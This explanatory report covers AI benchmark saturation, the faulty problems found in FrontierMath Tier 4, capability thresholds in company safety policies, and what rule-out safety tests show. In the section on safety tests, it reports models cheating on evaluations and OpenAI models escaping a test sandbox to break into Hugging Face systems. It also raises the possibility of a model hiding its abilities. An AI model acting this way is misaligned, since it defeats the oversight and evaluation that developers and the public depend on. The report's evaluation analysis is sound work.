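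The label "low" can also be misleading, because it does not guarantee that two scores differ reliably. By the usual 95% standard, they do only if R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. The last row of the table is labelled "low" although its R falls short of that standard. The index also does not measure closeness to the ceiling, which is the second half of the definition. Top scores of 31% and 29% on 400 tasks would give an index of 0.98 at the default setting, although the best model fails more than two thirds of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and that in such cases it does not mean models have mastered the task.

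Total scores also don't show which tasks each model solved. In the example, the better model solves 380 tasks and the other 368. If the better model solves everything the other does plus 12 more, the result is 12 to 0 on the tasks where they differ, which would almost never happen by chance. If they fail on entirely different tasks, the result is 32 to 20, which could easily be luck. Both cases have the same totals and therefore the same index.

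#### Does the choice of settings matter?

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results change with other settings. Only 23% of benchmarks kept the same label when α was changed from 0.5 to 0, and 18% did when it was changed to 1. When the first model was compared with the third instead of the fifth, 48% kept their label. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.92 respectively, where 1 means an identical order. Most benchmarks that changed labels moved only to a neighbouring label.

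The authors conclude that the ranking is stable even though the values shift. A stable ranking supports their comparisons between groups of benchmarks, but it offers less support for their headline result that nearly half of the benchmarks (29 of 60) are saturated, because that count depends on both α and the cut-off of 0.7.

They also tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark saturate:

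| Belief | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | More were saturated, but they were also 16 months older on average |
| Benchmarks written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert-made ones held up better at similar ages; fully synthetic ones were too recent to judge |
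| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No clear difference |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Older ones were more saturated; wide use had no clear effect once age was taken into account |
| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No clear difference |

The finding on private benchmarks is weak because it rests on only four. Saturation was modestly more common among older benchmarks, at about 55% of those over five years old compared with about 43% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age had one of the two most consistent effects when the researchers analysed all the factors together.

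The other consistent effect was that longer benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly because the index divides the gap by an uncertainty that shrinks as n grows. Longer tests do separate models better, as the item response formula implies, but we can't tell from the study how much of the pattern goes beyond that arithmetic.

Expert design may delay saturation without preventing it. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, among the benchmarks that had not saturated. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a later version made of small games with unexplained rules. The same model scored 62.7% with different supporting software, which carried forward only the notes the model selected. Whether the benchmark looks saturated therefore depends on the tester's software.

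### When the highest possible score is not 100%

On the item response curve, a sufficiently able model gets almost everything right, but on real benchmarks it can solve a problem correctly and still lose the mark. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Truong and colleagues looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong and used a language model to choose which ones people should check. Stanford University (2025) reports that 84% of the questions they flagged across nine popular benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. This figure covers only the flagged questions, not all the questions in those benchmarks.

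More complicated tasks leave more room for mistakes in the test itself. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues note in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) that experts often write tasks with unstated assumptions, incomplete descriptions of the computer system or overly rigid grading rules, and that human checkers cannot reliably catch these faults. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair computer programs. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working repairs.

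If an answer key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. That is the ceiling for models that don't repeat the key's errors, and those that reach it will bunch together there, as they would at 100% on a test with a correct key. A model that scores 97% must have given at least two of the key's wrong answers. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or the key may have been in its training data.

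Sometimes, though, the top of the scale is a true limit. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts on the 8 × 8 board ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that never loses from the starting position has reached the limit of that task, and no harder opponent could beat it. Two such programs may still differ in how often they beat weak players, because some positions make mistakes more likely. A perfect score counts as evidence of a true limit only if an argument about the task itself supports it, as the proof does for draughts. A set of 100 exam questions has no such argument.

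### FrontierMath Tier 4

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark of 300 problems, nearly all of them unpublished. Older benchmarks were becoming too easy to separate the leading models, but those models solved fewer than 2% of the FrontierMath problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. Each spent several weeks on a small research project, then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

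When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three of its 50 problems across all their attempts, and those solutions relied on correct but not fully justified assumptions. The best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's page of sample problems suggested that some might resist AI for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

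| Model | Score | Version of Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

#### The effect of faulty problems

Between the third and fourth rows, Epoch repaired the benchmark. OpenAI had found more mistakes in it than expected, so Epoch used two AI models to flag suspect problems and mathematicians to check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After the human checks ended in June, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

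Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public sample problem, from the easier tiers, with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

The repairs probably explain part of the jump from 38% to 83%. Of the original 50 problems, 19 were faulty, so at most 31 were sound. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 problems that counted towards the score. If all 18 were sound, it had already solved nearly 60% of the sound problems. Some of the faults may have been harmless, and if so, the repairs explain less of the jump.

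The audit also changes how an earlier plateau looks. Before it, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 120 runs by different models and found that extra runs added few new solutions. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved just one problem that had not been solved in any other run. A low test ceiling may partly explain this plateau, which had looked like a limit of the models. If about a third of the problems were fatally flawed, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 70%.

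#### Whether the scores reflect ability

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. If its models had done well by learning those solutions, they should have done better on these 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, although the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5, whose developer, Anthropic, did not have OpenAI's access, reached 90.2% on the corrected version.

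The final score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41, because two of the remaining 43 problems are public and do not count. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. AI models had then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, though no single run had solved them all. This suggests that the answer keys no longer prevent a perfect score.

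Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the same word. The benchmark could still separate some models. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, about 2.3 standard errors, is probably real, but its lead over Claude Fable 5, three problems or about 1.4 standard errors, could be chance. A successor to Astra could improve on its score by at most one problem, so Tier 4 can measure almost no further progress. Tier 4 was nearly as uninformative at launch, when the best models could solve only two or three problems, and it was most useful in the months between.

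Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has since begun auditing other benchmarks, under the name Benchmark Reviews. Epoch has also moved on to problems without known answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four AI systems solved none. That difference is too small to rank the systems reliably, so the benchmark won't separate them well until models are stronger.

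## Capability thresholds in AI safety policies: how the lines were drawn

When a benchmark saturates, its designers can write harder problems, but a company whose model crosses one of its own capability thresholds has committed to act, sometimes by delaying the model. It therefore matters where the company put the threshold and why. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed safety policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a policy by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

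### The thresholds now in force

The table below paraphrases three companies' thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The sources are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels called High and Critical; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which has Critical Capability Levels. The OpenAI document is the oldest, but the company was still using it in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cyberattacks.

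| Area | Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Biology | Anthropic, new weapons | Stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
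| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Biology | Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice |
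| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Cyberattacks | Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |
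| AI research | OpenAI, High | Do as much for the company's researchers as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have done in 2024 |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

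Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out damaging sabotage if they tried, but it has none for cyberattacks.

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level for biology or cyberattacks until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the High level for AI research requires stronger security. At the Critical level, the company has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

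Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks defences by how capable a thief they should stop. It recommends a little more than level 2 for biology and cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that has accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can automate any of the company's research teams. Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at a critical level.

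Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users and defences against theft. For automated AI research, it plans its own measures, such as logging and analysing all critical development work, but does not promise to meet its industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was stricter, describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy commits the company to delaying a model at the AI-research threshold only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In other cases, the company says it would strongly consider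 pausing.

### The people in the definitions

A human baseline comes from people who do the same tasks as the model, but the people in these thresholds usually have a different role. In the thresholds for known weapons, they are novices whom the model helps, so a model could cross the line with less knowledge of biology than a professor has. In Anthropic's threshold for new weapons and in the thresholds for automated research, they are specialists whom the model replaces. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe how well protected the targets are and don't mention a person's skill.

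Novices are a concern because there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to. Among 300 leading specialists, the expected number of attackers is 0.0003, but among 30 million people with a basic technical education it is 30. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company might worry about a model that teaches graduates what specialists already know. Helping experts is dangerous because they could create worse threats. OpenAI associates its Critical level in biology with new threats that could kill millions.

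### The case for calling the thresholds conventional

In the policies that METR compared, companies that studied the same danger often put their thresholds in different places, which suggests that the thresholds were not simply facts about danger. Microsoft rated a model "medium" if it gave some help to a PhD-level expert with a known weapon, "high" if it gave meaningful help to someone with a science or engineering education, and "critical" if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had a single biological threshold, which a model reached if it could help someone with only introductory experience of biology, or help design much more damaging new weapons.

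Several of the numbers and dates also seem to have been chosen for convenience. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools, Anthropic mentions the best AI models of 2023 in its threshold for new weapons, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic allows automated researchers to cost up to five times as much as human ones, while Google DeepMind requires roughly equal costs. Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy why it chose five rather than three or ten.

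OpenAI also has two definitions of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its financial figure is more than a hundred times lower, yet its middle and top tiers for biology have almost exactly the same wording as High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*. If the amount of harm determined where the thresholds go, such a large change should have moved them. A possible defence is that anyone able to start an epidemic that kills 50 people could probably start one that kills thousands, so a single threshold serves for both. That defence is weaker for chemical weapons,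 which do not spread from person to person.

The best evidence for this argument comes from how the policies were revised. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and explained that the original had been partly "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company learned more about the threats. Snellen similarly admitted that he had arbitrarily assumed his five minutes of arc.

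The threshold for AI research has changed even more. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, so a model that could do all of a junior researcher's work, but no more, would have crossed a threshold in 2025 but would not cross the remaining one today. Anthropic revised that remaining threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to apply.

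OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their levels too. METR notes that OpenAI's o1-preview model had reached a "medium" threshold, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced OpenAI's levels to High and Critical. In August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

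The evidence that companies move the line whenever a model gets close to it is mixed. A company learns what its own definition means mainly by trying to apply it, so we should expect revisions when a model nears a threshold, even from a company that doesn't want to weaken its policy. Some changes made the policies stricter. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels below its critical ones, including one for models that could help cause significant but not severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework, it also required more monitoring of Astra.

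Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has hardly changed. The May 2025 version, as quoted by METR, also refers to someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree. The 2026 version leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, and adds that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The required response did change that May. Anthropic decided that its security standard for such models did not need to stop sophisticated insiders, because it thought people were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its filters than by stealing it. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to that standard. Checking whether companies adjust their policies to suit their products therefore means looking at the safeguards as well as the thresholds.

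### The case that they follow from routes to harm

Companies that set capability thresholds start from consequences, whereas Snellen did not consider what would happen to people who failed to read his letters. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of them.

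Anthropic's threshold for new weapons shows how this works. To make and use such a weapon, a team has to design it, check that it works, prepare it in a usable form and spread it. Even for a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs, Anthropic considers the shortage of world-leading experts the main barrier. A model that can replace those experts removes that barrier and makes an attack more likely, whatever the company writes in its policy.

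OpenAI applies a similar filter before it sets any threshold. It tracks an area only if it can identify a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm there and can measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be one that tools from about 2021 could not have caused in the same way, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A general exam in law or history would not qualify, however well a model did on it.

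Moving the 6/6 line would not make anyone see worse, but a capability threshold set too high can delay safeguards until it is too late. This would happen if a company set its threshold at helping graduates make a weapon when school-leavers could already make one with the same model.

Analysing a route to harm rarely shows exactly where to draw the line. Suppose that a novice must get past five hurdles to make a weapon and has the same chance, p, at each. The chance of getting past all five is p⁵, which is 3% when p is 50%, 17% when p is 70% and 59% when p is 90%. As better help from a model raises p, the danger rises steeply but without a jump. Two companies could therefore analyse the same route correctly and still draw the line in different places. A company that would not accept a 10% chance of success has to draw it where p is about 63%, while one that would accept anything up to 50%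 can wait until p is about 87%.

### Harm, tolerance and indicator

Separating the choices that go into a threshold makes the disagreement easier to settle. Lawmakers who set an eyesight standard for drivers first choose the harm they want to prevent, which is collisions. They then decide how much extra risk of collisions is too much. Finally, they choose an indicator that an examiner can check, such as an acuity of 6/12.

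In AI safety policies, the choice of harm depends least on convention. Mass death from disease is bad whatever companies agree on, though they can disagree about whether to include large-scale manipulation, which Google DeepMind does on an exploratory basis.

Deciding how much is too much is a judgement about values and trade-offs. The policies mostly express it with words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially", which careful readers could apply differently. Still, the judgement rests on reasons that other people can dispute. Google DeepMind, for example, accepts that governments might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but recommends only modest security for such a model because it expects automated defences to help and thinks stronger measures would slow innovation too much. Someone who doubted that defenders would keep up could argue for a higher level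 of security, whereas nobody could refute Snellen's choice of five minutes of arc in the same way.

Convention most influences the choice of indicator. For example, a cut-off of 70% on a benchmark would be about as conventional as the 6/6 line. OpenAI decides in advance what score on a set of tests may mean that a model has reached a new tier, but it describes the tests as approximations and also looks at other evidence, including trials by experts. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and may move them if it judges that the model is still far from that level. Anthropic used to specify its tests beforehand and keep a sixfold safety margin in computing power, but gave up both in 2024 because predefined tests could miss new risks and nobody knew enough to calculate the right margin. According to METR, xAI and the coding company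 Magic rely much more on benchmark scores than most other companies do.

It is fair to say that people set the indicators for AI capability thresholds in much the same way as Donders and Snellen set their lines for eyesight. The argument from eyesight to AI assumed this of AI's lines in general, but it is only partly true of the tolerated risk and not true of the harm.

### Why a threshold does not saturate

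A driver whose new glasses improve acuity from 6/12 to 6/4 still passes the eyesight test, and the result is still correct. A capability threshold also keeps working after models cross it. A benchmark is meant to show differences between models, so saturation ruins it. A threshold only has to separate models that need stronger safeguards from those that don't. It would still do this if every new model were above it, provided the company could still tell which side a model was on. Saturation can affect the tests the company uses to decide this, but not the definition of the threshold.

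The drawback is that every model above the line gets the same label. OpenAI's two levels divide models into three groups for each kind of danger, so a model that only just qualifies as Critical is grouped with one that is far more capable. A fixed list of safeguards for that group might suit the first model but be far too weak for the second. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and has stopped writing them for future models. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their actual systems are safe. This helps because a more capable model needs a stronger argument even if its label is the same, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has done enough.

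The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires companies to define at least one tier of risk that the model has not yet reached. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's legal framework has nearly the same wording as Critical, the level that Astra reached, so a company using that scale for such a model would have to add a higher tier.

A threshold can also stop sorting models correctly if its baseline moves. For example, a novice might have a 2% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and each of six successive models might raise that chance by 5 percentage points. Each model would add little compared with its predecessor, but the sixth would bring the chance to 32%. A company that always used the latest public model as its baseline might never find that a new model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2021, and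 Google DeepMind avoids it by comparing models with a world without generative AI.

Companies may again measure risk against a moving baseline when they decide what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if other companies already offer similar models with weak safeguards. This reasoning could make each release look acceptable compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if they play a major part in a decision, its board and an independent trust must approve it. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant.

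### Training compute as a proxy

Some laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models above 10²⁶, or above 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 uses 10²⁶ in its definition of a frontier model. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about four months.

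Compute is a practical indicator because a developer can estimate it before training begins, without running any tests, and a model cannot disguise it by answering badly on purpose. But compute is an input, and a model's danger depends on what it can do. A licensing authority would be using age in a similar way if it tested the eyesight only of drivers over 70. It would find many people with poor sight at little expense, but would miss a 50-year-old driver with cataracts.

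Models can fall below a compute line because developers learn to get more from each operation. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon afterwards, the compute required would fall below the European line of 10²⁵, though the ability would be just as dangerous.

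A compute line can also wrongly include a model whose developers used a great deal of computing power to little effect. That matters less if crossing the line leads only to closer examination. In the European system, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above 10²⁵, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line as posing one. Both decisions require evidence of what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, so the company needs that evidence, from tests and expert judgement, from the start.

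## What a safety test shows once a model passes it

Companies usually use *rule-out tests* to show that a model is below a capability threshold. They give the model tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do, and treat failure as evidence that the model is below it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a template for this reasoning in November 2024 and called it an "inability" argument.

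### The rule-out argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with the dangerous ability could do the tested tasks.
2. The testers saw the best performance the model is capable of.
3. The model failed the tasks.
4. So the model does not have the dangerous ability.

Anthropic used a version of the opening premise in 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 on hacking exercises. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes the company's view that consistent success was "likely a minimum requirement" for giving meaningful help with cyber operations.

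If a model passes, the third premise is false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. It doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, because the tasks set only a minimum. Similarly, British drivers must meet the 6/12 eyesight standard, but meeting it doesn't show that someone can drive.

A pass is more worrying when fewer harmless models would also pass. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is above a threshold. The pass rates below are invented, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

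| Test | Pass rate, models above | Pass rate, models below | Chance of being above after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 95% | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| Easy and badly run | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Failing the easy test is reassuring, but passing it only raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 28%. Passing the demanding test is strong evidence of danger. In the last row, the testers prompted the models so poorly that many dangerous ones fail, so the result gives no information about whether a model is dangerous.

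Some safety tests have understated what a model can do. Stein-Perlman reports that outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods and raised a score from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its result on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. AISI found in 2026 that allowing AI systems more computing power during a test changed both their measured ability and how fast AI seemed to be improving. An optometrist should similarly try the best lenses before recording that a patient can't read a line.

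Stein-Perlman mainly complained that companies did not explain what result would have changed their minds. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI judged it below the High threshold without explaining why. The company may have been right, since passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the published results no longer supported its conclusion.

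A pass can also mislead if the model cheated, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an extreme case from that month. OpenAI's models escaped the isolated system where the company was testing their hacking, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat. The cheating made their test scores unreliable, but the break-in was direct evidence that they could attack real systems.

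### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's policy still included the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic had set test scores in advance, and a model that scored below them would clearly be under the threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, reports that the model had roughly reached those scores.

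Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes some of the results. On a task to make a piece of low-level code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. It used experimental supporting software that more than doubled its result with the usual software, so the usual set-up had missed much of what the model could do. On a set of 45 hard software repairs, it solved about 21 on average, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 50%.

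Opus 4.6 had exhausted most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five more optimistic employees. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

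METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so the result would still have been 0 out of 16 if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance. Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied danger, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question in the opposite direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The wording may also have influenced people, because the question in the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

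Mowshowitz thought it was right to release the model with the safeguards it had, but objected that a company must rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, not merely judge it unlikely. In his view, a 10% chance that the model could replace a researcher would already call for the stronger safeguards. The disagreement over the survey is mainly about this standard. The 16 answers of "unlikely" are relevant evidence if safeguards are due only when a model has probably crossed the line, but under his standard the survey should have asked whether respondents could rule that out.

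METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have used that second kind of evidence in February, because it only became available after the model's release.

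A wrong answer about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have done less harm than the dispute suggests. Crossing it required security that Opus 4.6 already had, plus a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised to write a report meeting that requirement for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on such "difficult and subjective assessments".

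Biology was a partial exception because some of its tests were still useful. Most of the automated ones no longer helped Anthropic rule out the next threshold, which was substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In one trial, people with access to the model did about twice as well at creative biology tasks as people without it, but experts judged none of the plans likely to succeed. In another, on laboratory protocols, Opus 4.6 helped slightly less than its predecessor and still made critical errors that would have ruined the work. Anthropic could still cite a failure in biology as evidence that the model was below the threshold, though it admitted that the result was less clear than it would have liked.

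Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. It described its tests as saturated, with Opus 4.6 scoring about 100% on one benchmark and 66% on another, and said the model had shown abilities the tests did not capture. Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. The company did not consider this a significant risk with that model, but another model could use the same access to hide its abilities.

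Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 instead compares the new model with the company's most capable one and concludes that its abilities go no further. This is easier than ruling out a dangerous ability directly, but it depends on the earlier judgement about the stronger model, and a company can't use it for a model that is more capable than all its earlier ones.

### OpenAI's response when it could not rule a level out

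In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule that out.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including during training. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, so in this case it had taken measures early that it would have needed anyway.

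Anthropic had made a similar choice in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model might have had dangerous biological abilities. A company can therefore use different rules for different dangers, and readers of its policy need to know which one applies. Unless the tests are hard enough, finding no proof that a model crossed the line does not show that it stayed below it.

### AISI's simulated networks

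AISI builds simulated company networks to measure how well a model can carry out a many-step attack without human help. The first one a model completed was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. Completing it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

| Results published | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
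| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* mentions the same limit for GPT-5.5, the second model to complete the simulated network.

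Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower the following month.

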